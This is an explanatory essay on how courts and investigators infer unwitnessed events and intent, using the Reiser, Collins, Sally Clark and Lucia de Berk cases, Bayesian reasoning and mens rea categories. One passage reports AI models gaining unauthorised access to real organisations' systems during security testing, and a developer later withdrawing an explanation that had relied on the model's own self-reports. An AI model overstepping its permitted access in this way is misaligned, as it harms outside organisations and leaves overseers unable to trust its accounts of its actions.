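# How courts and investigators establish unobservable past events and mental states

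## What does it take to prove something nobody saw?

Courts, police and other investigators often have to decide what happened when nobody saw it, and what a person intended when only that person could know. The fact-finder is whoever makes this decision, which is a jury or judge in a criminal trial and a panel or single investigator in an inquiry. Fact-finders reason from what an event left behind, such as stains, records, memories and remarks, and they eventually have to decide even when there is little evidence.

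A murder case from California shows most of the difficulties. On 3 September 2006 Nina Reiser, who was divorcing the software engineer Hans Reiser, dropped their two children at his house in the Oakland hills and disappeared. Nobody had seen him harm her, and police had no body. According to CBS News' *Betrayal* (2008), they found a smear of her blood on a post inside the house, and her minivan three miles away with her groceries still in it and her phone, which had no battery. Hans Reiser's car turned up without its front passenger seat. He was carrying nearly $9,000 in cash, his passport and a phone that also had no battery. Techpartner.news reported that the car contained books about police procedures.

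The defence suggested that Nina Reiser had gone back to Russia, where she was born. Unlike the prosecution, it also had an eyewitness. The couple's son, who was seven at the time, said his mother had asked the children for a hug and then driven off. Hans Reiser told the same story during eleven days of testimony. On 28 April 2008 the jury convicted him of first-degree murder, which here means a deliberate and premeditated killing.

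Ten weeks later he led police to her grave in exchange for being allowed to plead guilty to second-degree murder instead. In a taped statement that August, he said he had hit her in the face and strangled her while the children played computer games in another room, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Reiser wrongful death trial begins today*.

### The act and the state of mind

The jury had to decide whether the killing had happened and whether Reiser had planned it. A camera in the right room would have captured the killing, but it would not have shown whether he had planned it.

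Once he had confessed and produced the body, nobody could seriously doubt that he had killed her, but the account of his intention still rests on his word. He told the authorities he had become "enraged", which fits second-degree murder better than the jury's verdict, but he said so under a deal that depended on the lesser charge. ABC7 Chicago reported that when the children's wrongful-death suit against him came to trial in 2012, he asked prospective jurors whether it would be moral to kill someone to protect the innocent. That sounds more like a purpose than a loss of temper, and finding the body doesn't settle which account is nearer the truth.

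Criminal law also separates the act from the state of mind. Most serious crimes have an act element, which is what the defendant did, and a mental element (mens rea), which may be purpose, knowledge, recklessness or another state, depending on the crime. The prosecution must prove both under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025), a model instruction that judges read to juries.

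### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Direct evidence, if believed, establishes the disputed fact without further inference. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 223. Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) gives the example of a witness who testifies that he saw rain outside the courthouse. Circumstantial evidence is evidence of one fact from which the fact-finder must infer another. The Ninth Circuit's *6.8 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, gives the example of someone who wakes to a wet sidewalk and may conclude that it rained in the night, although a garden hose left running would explain the water just as well.

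Almost all the evidence against Reiser was circumstantial, and he offered innocent explanations for some of it. He testified, for instance, that he had removed a seat from his car to make more room to sleep. His son's account that his mother had left the house alive was direct evidence, but it was wrong.

American law does not rank circumstantial evidence below direct evidence, though people often use "circumstantial" to mean "weak". Federal judges in the Ninth Circuit tell jurors that either kind can prove any fact and that it is up to them how much weight to give each. A fixed ranking would be a mistake because direct evidence also requires an inference. Jurors don't have to infer one fact from another, but they still have to infer what happened from what a witness reports.

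Direct evidence of intent can come only from the person who had it, so everyone else has to infer it. In California, jurors may rely on circumstantial evidence to find the required intent only if that is the only reasonable conclusion the evidence supports. If they could also reasonably conclude that the defendant lacked the intent, they must treat it as unproved.

The restriction makes some difference in a case like Reiser's. Stripping a car and carrying a passport are good evidence that a man has something to hide, but much weaker evidence that he planned to kill, since someone who had killed in a rage would have the same reasons to hide the body. A jury needs other evidence to find premeditation.

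### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed claim, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries it. The defendant is presumed innocent and need not offer any account of what happened. In a civil suit, like the one Reiser's children brought, the burden falls mainly on the person suing. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which courts are reluctant to express as a number.

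The burden of proof can be hard to meet. Paul Hora, who prosecuted Reiser, had to persuade the jury that a woman whose body nobody had found was dead and not living quietly in Russia. The burden can also shift to the defence. One juror later told CBS News, about whether she was dead, that "there was nothing that told us she wasn't". Taken literally, this would require the defence to prove she was alive. But a remark to a television crew is a poor guide to three days of deliberation, and the jury also had evidence that she was dead, including testimony that she would never have left her children.

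### From investigation to appeal

Earlier decisions in a case determine much of what the fact-finder sees before reaching a verdict. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, describe the sequence in the United States. The police, who work in more than 18,000 separate agencies, control the scope of the investigation and collect the evidence. A prosecutor reviews it and decides whether to bring charges. A judge then rules on what the jury may hear. In the Reiser case, the judge kept the jury from hearing that a former lover of Nina Reiser had told police he had killed eight or more people. He later told CBS News that he had made the number up so that the police would leave him alone.

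Plea bargains, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence or a lesser charge, resolve more than 90% of American cases without a jury, according to Toglia and colleagues. In England and Wales, where the discounts are smaller, about 70 to 80% of defendants plead guilty. The Netherlands has no established guilty-plea system.

A guilty plea replaces fact-finding with an admission, and people decide whether to admit guilt partly by what they get in return. Reiser's lawyer, William Du Bois, told ABC7 News that the court had offered his client three years for manslaughter, and that in Reiser's position he would have accepted whether or not he had anything to do with the disappearance. Hora replied that he himself had never offered a deal, because his first requirement was the body. Reiser turned out to be guilty, but Du Bois's reasoning also applies to an innocent person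 facing 25 years to life, and innocent people do plead guilty. Of 420 recognised wrongful convictions in England and Wales, 87 began with a guilty plea, 77 of them in the Post Office scandal, a run of prosecutions that relied on faulty accounting software.

People convicted in the United States can appeal, but appellate judges mostly review the trial record for legal and procedural errors rather than decide again what happened. They generally do not reconsider whether a witness was believable. Toglia and colleagues report a review of the first 200 Americans officially cleared by DNA evidence. Only 28 of them had won relief from an appellate court. In the other cases the judges had upheld the conviction, often citing "overwhelming" evidence of guilt or calling the trial court's errors harmless. Because those judges were mostly not deciding whether the prisoner was innocent, the figure is a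 poor measure of their skill, but it does show that a conviction upheld on appeal has not necessarily been checked for factual accuracy.

### Two ways of finding facts

The American and English systems are adversarial. Two opposing parties each gather and present evidence, each questions the other's witnesses, and a jury that has investigated nothing chooses between them. The Dutch system belongs to the inquisitorial tradition, in which professional judges are themselves responsible for establishing what happened. They rely on a dossier of police reports, witness statements and expert opinions, which the prosecution compiles during the investigation. Because the dossier is so full, Dutch judges rarely question witnesses at the hearing. The comparison by Toglia and colleagues brings out several further differences in how the three jurisdictions handle serious cases:

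| | United States | England and Wales | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finder | Jury, usually of 12 but sometimes as few as 6 | Jury of 12 | Panel of three judges |
| Votes needed to convict | All | All, or a majority of at least 10 to 2 | Majority of the judges |
| Judge's part in a jury trial | Rules on law and procedure | Also sums up, and may comment on the weight of the evidence | No juries |
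| What an appeal examines | Legal and procedural errors | Whether the conviction is "unsafe", including on factual grounds | The whole case afresh, before three new judges |

Each arrangement has a characteristic weak point. An adversarial trial tests evidence only as well as the opposing lawyer does, and the US registry of exonerations lists inadequate legal defence in 1,066 of its 3,797 cases since 1989. Judges who work from a dossier depend on whoever filled it. Seven of the 15 known Dutch exonerations involved a false confession, which on paper can look much like a true one. (In neither country does the listing show that the flaw caused the conviction.)

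Nobody knows which system makes fewer mistakes. The registries define their cases differently and cover different periods, and the countries differ in size and in how hard people look for errors. Toglia and colleagues warn that the differences between jurisdictions are difficult to interpret.

### Two errors, and no answer sheet

A fact-finder makes a false conviction by convicting someone of a crime they did not commit or that never took place. Acquitting someone who did commit the crime is a false acquittal. Either error can happen without anyone breaking a rule. If the Reiser jury had thought the evidence too thin and acquitted him, it might have applied the law faithfully and still freed a killer. A jury can also convict the right person of the wrong crime, as this one did if Reiser's story of a sudden rage is true.

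Unlike weather forecasters, who can check their predictions the next day, courts usually never learn whether they were right, because the trial is itself the best available attempt to find out and no better one follows. They lack what researchers call ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the procedure under test. The Reiser case was an exception, because Reiser led police to the body in exchange for a lesser charge. The grave lay at least 40 yards from any path, and a police lieutenant quoted in CBS News' *Killer Led Cops To Body For Lesser Charge* thought that searchers would probably never have found it without his directions. Reiser had a reason to give them only because the jury had convicted him. If it had acquitted him, he would have had nothing to bargain for, and the error would have gone undiscovered.

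Another reason false acquittals are harder to discover is that authorities in the United States have little cause to keep investigating after an acquittal, because the Constitution bars trying a person twice for the same offence. A rare exception followed the murder of a woman and two of her daughters in North Carolina in 1985. A jury convicted Timothy Hennis, an army sergeant, but he won an appeal and a second jury acquitted him. In 2006 investigators obtained DNA evidence linking him to the crime. The state could not try him again, but the army could, because it prosecutes under federal authority. A court-martial convicted him in 2010, which means at least one of the three verdicts was wrong.

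Known false convictions are more numerous, but how many come to light depends on who is searching. In the UK registry, 260 of the 507 recorded cases reached the appeal courts through the Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that began work only in the 1990s. Without the commission, most of those wrongful convictions might still count as correct verdicts. A count of exonerations therefore gives only a minimum number of false convictions, and estimating the true rate takes further argument.

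The alternative is to run experiments in which the researchers already know the truth. They stage a theft in front of witnesses, ask volunteers to lie or tell the truth, or give fingerprint examiners prints whose source is known, and then count the mistakes. Unlike exoneration records, these experiments can isolate a cause, but they are less realistic. Toglia and colleagues point out that about 80% of US exonerations involve several contributing factors, which may enter at different stages of an investigation and trial, while a typical experiment varies a few things at once in a controlled setting.

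### The same questions about machines

Investigators of AI systems have begun to face both kinds of hidden fact. The AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Two of those organisations had not noticed until the company contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Unlike the killing of Nina Reiser, these acts left a detailed record in transcripts of what the models wrote and did. But there were far too many transcripts for people to read, and the first search missed a fourth incident.

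The models' state of mind, if that is the right phrase, was harder to establish. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September 2026 it withdrew that conclusion, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a bad action does not by itself prove bad intent, because it can come from simple confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* draws a distinction that a criminal lawyer would recognise. It calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was going against what its user intended, and a mistake if it did not. The same essay cautions that models may not have coherent, human-like motives. Schneider and Breitinger, whose work is reviewed in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*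 (2026), avoid the language of motive and ask whether an AI system caused an event and, if so, what triggered the action. A developer deciding whether to keep such a system running still needs to know what it did while nobody was watching and what it was trying to do.

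## How are pieces of circumstantial evidence combined?

No single piece of the circumstantial evidence against Hans Reiser, such as the smear of blood or the missing car seat, would have proved a killing. Jurors had to decide how strongly the pieces together pointed to one. Probability theory offers a rule for combining evidence, but most jurors seem to rely on something closer to storytelling.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

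A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, even if it looks incriminating. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, give the example of Barry George, whom an English jury convicted of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. Police had found a particle of firearm residue in his pocket. Scientists later concluded that the particle was as likely to be there if he hadn't fired the gun as if he had.

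Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a belief, shows what to do with the ratio. In its odds form the rule is:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the fact-finder considers the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose a fact-finder starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a certain man committed a burglary. A shoe mark at the scene resembles his trainers, with a likelihood ratio of 20. A neighbour reports seeing his car outside the house (50), and so does her husband (10). Multiplying gives:

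*1/1,000 × 20 × 50 × 10 = 10/1*

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

The multiplication works only if the items are independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probability of the others, whether we assume the man is guilty or innocent. Suppose the husband never looked out of the window and is repeating what his wife told him. Given her report, he would say the same thing whether or not the man was guilty, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds then fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If instead she called him to the window and told him whose car it was, his report has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 10, but nobody could say exactly what it is.

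### Chains and strands

The shoe mark and the neighbour's report each add support separately, so if one turns out to be worthless, the other keeps its value. Evidence can also form a chain, in which each step depends on the one before and any step can fail. For example, a witness says the burglar had a tattoo, and investigators infer that he did, and then that the tattooed suspect is probably the burglar.

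One weak link in a chain of inferences can make the evidence much weaker. Suppose the suspect has a tattoo that only one man in 1,000 has. If we knew that the burglar had it too, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000. But suppose we only have a witness who reports such a tattoo 90% of the time when it is there and 10% of the time when it isn't. The chance of the report is 90% if the suspect is the burglar and about 10% if someone else is, with nearly all of that 10% coming from mistakes. The ratio is therefore about 9. For the same reason, a laboratory's error rate limits how strong a forensic match can be as evidence. Chains of inference become more dangerous when people forget that the early links were inferences, as American intelligence analysts did in their estimate of Iraq's weapons.

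In 1913, the American law professor John Henry Wigmore proposed a way of drawing these structures (Goodwin, 2000). A Wigmore chart has the fact to be proved at the top, with each piece of evidence beneath whatever it supports or undermines. Wigmore used numbered symbols and a separate key, but the chart below uses words instead.

The Supreme Court of California's opinion in *People v. Collins* (1968) describes a 1964 robbery in a Los Angeles alley. Somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground and took her purse, and she saw a young blonde woman running away. John Bass, who was nearby, saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins.

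```
MALCOLM COLLINS DROVE THE GETAWAY CAR
|
+-- He looked like the driver
|     +-- Bass identified him at the trial
|     |     +-- (against) Bass had been unsure at the police line-up
|     +-- Bass saw a beard and a moustache
|           +-- (against) Collins said he had shaved on 2 June
|                 +-- (reply) Testimony that he had a beard on 19 June
|
+-- His car was yellow, with a white top
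|
+-- He had money from the purse
|     +-- He paid $35 in fines the next day; the purse held $35 to $40
|           +-- (against) He said he had won the money gambling
|                 +-- (reply) Janet said it came from her wages
|
+-- He behaved like a guilty man
|     +-- He ran from the police and hid in a neighbour's closet
|
+-- (against) He was somewhere else
      +-- The couple said they drove straight to a friend's house
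            +-- (reply) The friend could not recall the date
```

The money evidence forms a chain, because the $35 counts against Collins only if it came from the purse. The money and the flight are separate strands. The identification, the beard and the moustache all depend on Bass's eyesight and memory, so they are not three independent items. The chart shows this dependence clearly, but the reader still has to decide how much weight to give each item.

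### How jurors build a story

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) proposed the story model, in which jurors turn the evidence into a story with motives, actions and consequences, and fill in the gaps from what they know about how people behave. The jurors then learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best fits the story.

A juror may construct several stories and will usually accept the most coherent one. A story is coherent if it has all its parts, doesn't contradict itself and resembles things that happen in the world. According to the Open University's *Jury decision making*, the model also assumes that jurors are more likely to accept a story that explains more of the evidence. If two stories seem coherent, jurors should be less sure of either.

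Earlier studies had found that jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories, but the jurors could have chosen a verdict first and made up the story afterwards. Pennington and Hastie therefore tested whether making a story easier to construct would change the verdict. They played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence. Each side's sentences came either in the order the events happened or in the order the witnesses testified. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

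| Share voting guilty | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same evidence, so its order alone changed the share of guilty votes by as much as 47 percentage points. Real jurors hear days of testimony and then argue about it, so the effect on real verdicts may be much smaller. Still, there is no obvious good reason for order to affect a verdict. The students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, though they split almost evenly between guilty and not guilty.

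Constructing a story has an advantage over multiplying probabilities, because a juror who asks how the events fit together is bound to notice some of the connections between them. But adding a motive and a quarrel to a bare account of a killing, which makes it more complete and usually more convincing, also makes it less probable, because more things have to be true.

### The Collins case

In the Collins trial, the robbery victim, Brooks, could not identify Janet Collins and had never seen Malcolm. The prosecutor therefore called a mathematics instructor and asked him to assume a probability for each of six features: a partly yellow car (1 in 10), a man with a moustache (1 in 4), a Black man with a beard (1 in 10), a girl with a ponytail (1 in 10), a girl with blonde hair (1 in 3) and an interracial couple in a car (1 in 1,000). Their product is 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple,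 and in 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction; Janet had not appealed.

The prosecutor had made up the six figures. The instructor admitted on the stand that he couldn't give a probability for a yellow car. The features also overlap, since most men with beards have moustaches. If all of them did, the moustache would add no information, and multiplying the other five figures would give 1 in 3 million.

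The argument would have failed even with better figures, because the prosecutor also misread the result. He treated 1 in 12 million as the probability that the Collinses were innocent, when at best it was the probability that a random couple would match the description. This mistake is now known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which a suspect's blood matches blood at a crime scene and 5% of unconnected people would match too. If the other evidence made him only 1% likely to be the source, the match raises that to about 17%, not to the 95% found by subtracting 5% from 100%.

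The California judges showed that the figure of 1 in 12 million proved little. Suppose 12 million couples could have been in the area. On average one would match, but the actual number could be different. The chance of no matching couple is about 37%, of exactly one about 37%, and of two or more about 26%. The witnesses had seen a matching couple, so there was at least one. Given that, the chance that at least one other couple matched besides the Collinses is 26 in 63, or just over 40%.

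All this assumes that the witnesses described the robbers correctly. The judges pointed out that the driver might have worn a false beard, and that Brooks couldn't say whether the woman she saw had a ponytail.

Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake, dismissing a match as worthless because many other people also match. In a town of 10,000 people, a 5% match rate means about 500 people match. The match still raises the probability that the defendant is the source from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500, and other evidence may rule out many of those 500. In the Collins case, the fines and the flight were still some evidence of guilt, though nobody knows whether the couple did it.

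### Sally Clark

Sally Clark, an Englishwoman, had two sons who died within weeks of birth, Christopher in 1996 and Harry in 1998. At her murder trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of one death from sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two, which he compared to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National and winning four years running. The jury convicted her of both murders.

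Squaring the 1 in 8,543 figure is correct only if the first death makes the second no more likely. In his expert statement, *Sally Clark Appeal*, the statistician Philip Dawid called this "a very extreme" assumption, because brothers share genes and a home, either of which might predispose both to SIDS. He also thought the figure itself was less certain than it looked. On his rough reconstruction of the data, the true rate could easily have been three times higher, and squaring that would give 1 in 9 million. Taking everything into account, he found it hard to rule out a probability of 1 in a million or higher.

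The more serious mistake was to consider only one explanation, when two baby deaths in a family are extremely rare whatever the cause. Dawid applied Meadow's method to murder, using official figures that classified 14 of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996 as murdered in their first year, and got a chance of about 1 in 2.2 billion that both babies in a family would be murdered. If a chance of 1 in 73 million were small enough to rule out SIDS, this even smaller chance would rule out murder too. Dawid meant the calculation to ridicule the method, but a fact-finder does have to compare the two explanations.

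He illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose two SIDS deaths happen in 1 family in 5 million and two murders in 1 family in 15 million. Before any medical evidence is considered, the odds of murder against SIDS are 1 to 3. If the medical findings are five times more probable after murder than after SIDS, the odds become 5 to 3, a 62.5% probability of murder, which few people would consider enough to convict.

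The Court of Appeal freed Clark in 2003 because the pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that Harry might have died of a bacterial infection. The judges added that the statistics would "in all probability" have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. The trial judge had warned the jury that courts do not convict people on statistics. The appeal judges suspected that the racing comparison had a major effect anyway, though they accepted that nobody would ever know.

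### Lucia de Berk

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk came under suspicion after gossip at her hospital about her childhood and personality. A court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders in 2003, and an appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven in 2004. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022), a criminologist told the first court that the probability of so many deaths happening on her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million.

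He had calculated a p-value for each of three hospitals and multiplied them. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if only chance is at work. A product of p-values is not a p-value, and it shrinks with every hospital added. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would have a product of about 1 in a million.

His model also assumed that incidents were equally likely on every nurse's shifts. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, allowed for differences between nurses and got 1 in 49 from the same data. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* gives a probability that may be as high as 1 in 25. These aren't probabilities that she was innocent either. At 1 in 49, about 20 of every 1,000 innocent nurses would have a record that unusual.

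Investigators had assembled much of the data with de Berk already in mind, so no calculation could have corrected it. They looked for further suspicious deaths at two other hospitals where she had worked. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified certain incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because she had been there. Anyone counting suspicious incidents would then inevitably find her present at a remarkable number of them. To avoid this, someone who doesn't know the rosters has to classify every death before anyone checks who was on duty.

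The 2004 appeal judges wrote that "a statistical calculation of probability" had played no part in their verdict, which rested on medical evidence. But some of the medical opinions already depended on her presence, so the reasoning was still circular without the calculation. The court acquitted her after a retrial in 2010.

### Should courts use explicit probabilities?

In 1970, Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley explained how Bayes' rule could help a court weigh evidence. The law professor Laurence Tribe replied the next year by attacking "trial by mathematics", a phrase the California judges had already used in the Collins case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tribe and later critics have argued that nobody can sensibly assess the probability of a person's guilt, that numbers dehumanise the trial, and that the Bayesian theory misdescribes how people weigh evidence.

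The prior odds are especially awkward in a criminal trial, because a juror would have to put a number on the defendant's guilt before hearing any evidence. The Collins judges had a more practical worry, that jurors would give too much weight to the evidence that can be expressed as a number, because nobody can calculate the chance that a witness is lying or mistaken. The Clark trial suggests that this worry was justified.

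Bayesians reply that the probabilities are degrees of belief, which can come from experience and be ranges rather than exact figures. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) defends Bayes' rule as a way to measure the strength of an inference, not as a method for deciding guilt. The Bayesians' best argument is that probability theory exposes mistakes that ordinary reasoning misses, such as Meadow's failure to compare the probability of SIDS with that of murder.

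Bayesian analysis is much less helpful when a case has many pieces of evidence that are related in complicated ways. The econometrician Aart de Vos tried it on the de Berk case, giving each piece of evidence its own likelihood ratio. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* points out how hard it is to see how such pieces are related, and nobody can safely multiply the ratios without knowing that.

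*Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014) separates two proposals that much of the argument conflates. One is that courts should reach verdicts by Bayes' rule, and the other is that they should accept likelihood ratios from forensic experts. In the 1990s, England's Court of Appeal rejected the first in *R v Adams*, objecting to jurors using Bayes' rule on non-scientific evidence.

The second came up in *R v T* in 2010. A jury had convicted T of murder partly because marks at the scene matched his Nike trainers. Redmayne and colleagues report that the expert had found the same sole pattern on 20% of the shoes in his laboratory's database. T's shoes would certainly produce the pattern, so its likelihood ratio was 1/0.2, or 5. He estimated that half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. With size and damage included, the combined ratio was about 100. He told the jury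 only that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the claim that T's shoes had made the marks.

The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal. It criticised the expert for leaving the calculation out of his report and ruled that footwear examiners should not use likelihood ratios at all, because the data were too poor. It thought only DNA and perhaps a few other fields had good enough statistics. It accepted that an examiner could say a shoe "could have made" a mark.

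The judges were right about the secrecy, and the data were a real difficulty. The expert had also said at trial that Nike distributed 786,000 pairs with that sole over about ten years, while Britons bought some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Taken at face value, those figures would make the ratio for the pattern nearly 400, not 5. Redmayne and colleagues think the laboratory's database may have been the better guide, since it contained the shoes of people suspected of crimes, who may not buy the same trainers as everyone else. But the expert's choice of data is a judgment that settles much of what the evidence is worth, so a court given a ratio of 5 should at least be told which shoes the expert counted. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies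 the prior odds. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), however, argues that the ratio in Bayes' rule is unavoidably personal and belongs to whoever is making the decision.

The court's remedy in *R v T* was worse than the problem. "Could have made" is true of any shoe that the examiner can't exclude, and jurors may well hear it as "probably made". In 2013, the Court of Appeal applied *R v T* to DNA and rejected the argument that an expert needs a statistical match probability to give an opinion on the value of a finding. English experts can therefore tell a jury how strongly a finding supports a claim based on experience alone, while *R v T* discourages most of them from using rough figures. An opposing expert can challenge a figure of 20% by counting a different sample of shoes, but an opinion based only on experience is much harder to challenge.

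## How do courts decide what a person intended or knew?

Fact-finders have to infer what a person intended from what he did, what he said and what he stood to gain. A shoe mark can help to show that a man was in a house, but no laboratory test can show what he meant to do there. Fact-finders also have to know which state of mind they are looking for, because the same fatal act can be murder, a lesser crime or no crime.

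### Four states of mind

Until the middle of the twentieth century, American criminal codes described guilty mental states with many overlapping terms. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures that reduced the terms to four. By 1983, 36 states had largely replaced their old codes with it, according to *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), a law review article that also tested the four terms on volunteers. The table adapts one of the article's examples, in which a man called John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash.

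| State of mind | Definition | John and the planks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | His conscious object is to cause the result | He leaves the planks there because he wants cyclists to crash |
| Knowledge | He is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it | He only wants to get on with his carpentry, but is practically certain that someone will crash |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | He realises that someone could well crash, and leaves the planks anyway |
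| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk, but isn't | He drops the planks without noticing |

Purpose depends on what John wants. The philosopher Antony Duff proposed a useful test, which is to ask whether John would think he had failed if nobody crashed. In both knowledge and recklessness, John sees a risk and accepts it for the sake of something else. They differ only in how large he thinks the risk is. Unlike the other three, negligence doesn't require jurors to decide what John was thinking, because they can find it by comparing him with a reasonable person.

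Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, while killing recklessly is manslaughter. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoding Guilty Minds* that this distinction can determine whether a defendant gets decades in prison or as little as probation. Most states also require premeditation for first-degree murder, the crime of which the jury convicted Hans Reiser.

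Many crimes require that the defendant knew a particular fact. A driver who crosses a border with cocaine in the boot usually commits no drug offence unless he knows it is there. If nobody disputes that the cocaine was there, his knowledge may be the only issue at trial.

In England, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. Courts therefore have to decide whether a defendant who wanted neither result, but knew that one of them would follow, intended it. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that they could infer intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords, then the highest court, thought this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.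 Jurors may find intention in such a case only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant realised it.

### Choosing not to know

A defendant may also avoid knowledge on purpose. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer bought a French company's deep fryer, copied everything except its cosmetic features and sold the copies to an American firm. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. The US Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

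The requirement of deliberate steps is meant to separate wilful blindness from recklessness, but the line is hard to draw. In a scenario from experiments by Ginther and colleagues, John's uncle, who is said to spend time with drug dealers, offers him $100 to take a duffel bag across the border. The uncle says with a wink that it contains coffee, and John puts it in the boot without opening it. Apart from not looking, John has done nothing to avoid finding out. Some critics of the doctrine object to making the prosecution prove a decision not to find out when the conduct was plainly reckless, while others object to convicting someone of knowing a fact he only suspected.

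### The evidence of intent

People rarely leave direct evidence of what they were thinking, apart from confessions, which can be false. In *People v. Anderson* (1968), the Supreme Court of California grouped the usual evidence of premeditation into planning, motive and the manner of the killing. The defendant had stabbed a ten-year-old girl more than 60 times, and a jury had convicted him of first-degree murder. The judges found no evidence of planning and no adequate evidence of a motive, and they thought that wounds scattered over her whole body suggested a frenzy more than a plan. The brutality of the killing was not evidence that he had thought about it beforehand, so they reduced the crime to second-degree murder.

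The way a person carried out an act can be evidence for or against intent. A single shot to the back of the head is good evidence of a purpose to kill, but a shove is not, even though it can also be fatal. How the person came to have a weapon matters too. Someone who brings a knife to a meeting has probably thought about using it, while someone who grabs one from the kitchen counter during an argument may not have.

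Evidence of planning is valuable because sudden rage doesn't explain it, but it has to date from before the act. The books about police procedures in Reiser's car would be evidence of planning only if he got them before his wife disappeared. If he got them afterwards, they suggest only that he was worried about the police.

A motive makes intent more probable, but usually not by much, since very few people with a motive such as a bitter divorce go on to kill. Motive also differs from intent. Someone who kills a dying relative out of pity has a sympathetic motive but clearly intends to kill. Statements such as threats can reveal both, but people often make threats they don't mean, and a juror who knows that a killing followed will find it hard to believe the threat was idle.

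Lies and concealment after the act are weak evidence of intent, as in Reiser's case, and can mislead jurors even about guilt. Under the 1981 ruling *R v Lucas*, English judges warn jurors that innocent people may lie out of shame or to bolster a true story. A lie supports guilt only if the defendant told it deliberately, about something that matters, and because he feared the truth. Concealment before or during the act is better evidence of what the person was thinking at the time. The fryer company hid the copying from its lawyer while he was checking for patents, obviously because it expected him to find one.

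Persistence is some of the best evidence of purpose. Someone who wants a result will try another method if the first fails. The psychologist William James noticed that iron filings blocked from a magnet by a card keep pressing against the card, whereas Romeo, blocked from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or looks for another way round. If a cyclist steers round John's planks and John then moves them into the new path, it is very hard to believe that he was thinking only about his carpentry. This is Duff's test applied to conduct, because John has treated the missed crash as a failure.

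### The brides in the bath

A pattern of similar deaths can also be evidence that an apparent accident was murder. In 1912 Bessie Mundy drowned in her bath in Herne Bay, England, shortly after making a will in favour of her husband, George Joseph Smith. An inquest treated her death as an accident. Alice Burnham drowned in a bath in Blackpool in 1913, and Margaret Lofty drowned in one in London in 1914. Smith had gone through a marriage ceremony with each woman, had taken each to a doctor shortly before her death and stood to gain money from all three deaths. The police investigated after Burnham's father read about Lofty's death in a newspaper and noticed its similarity to his daughter's.

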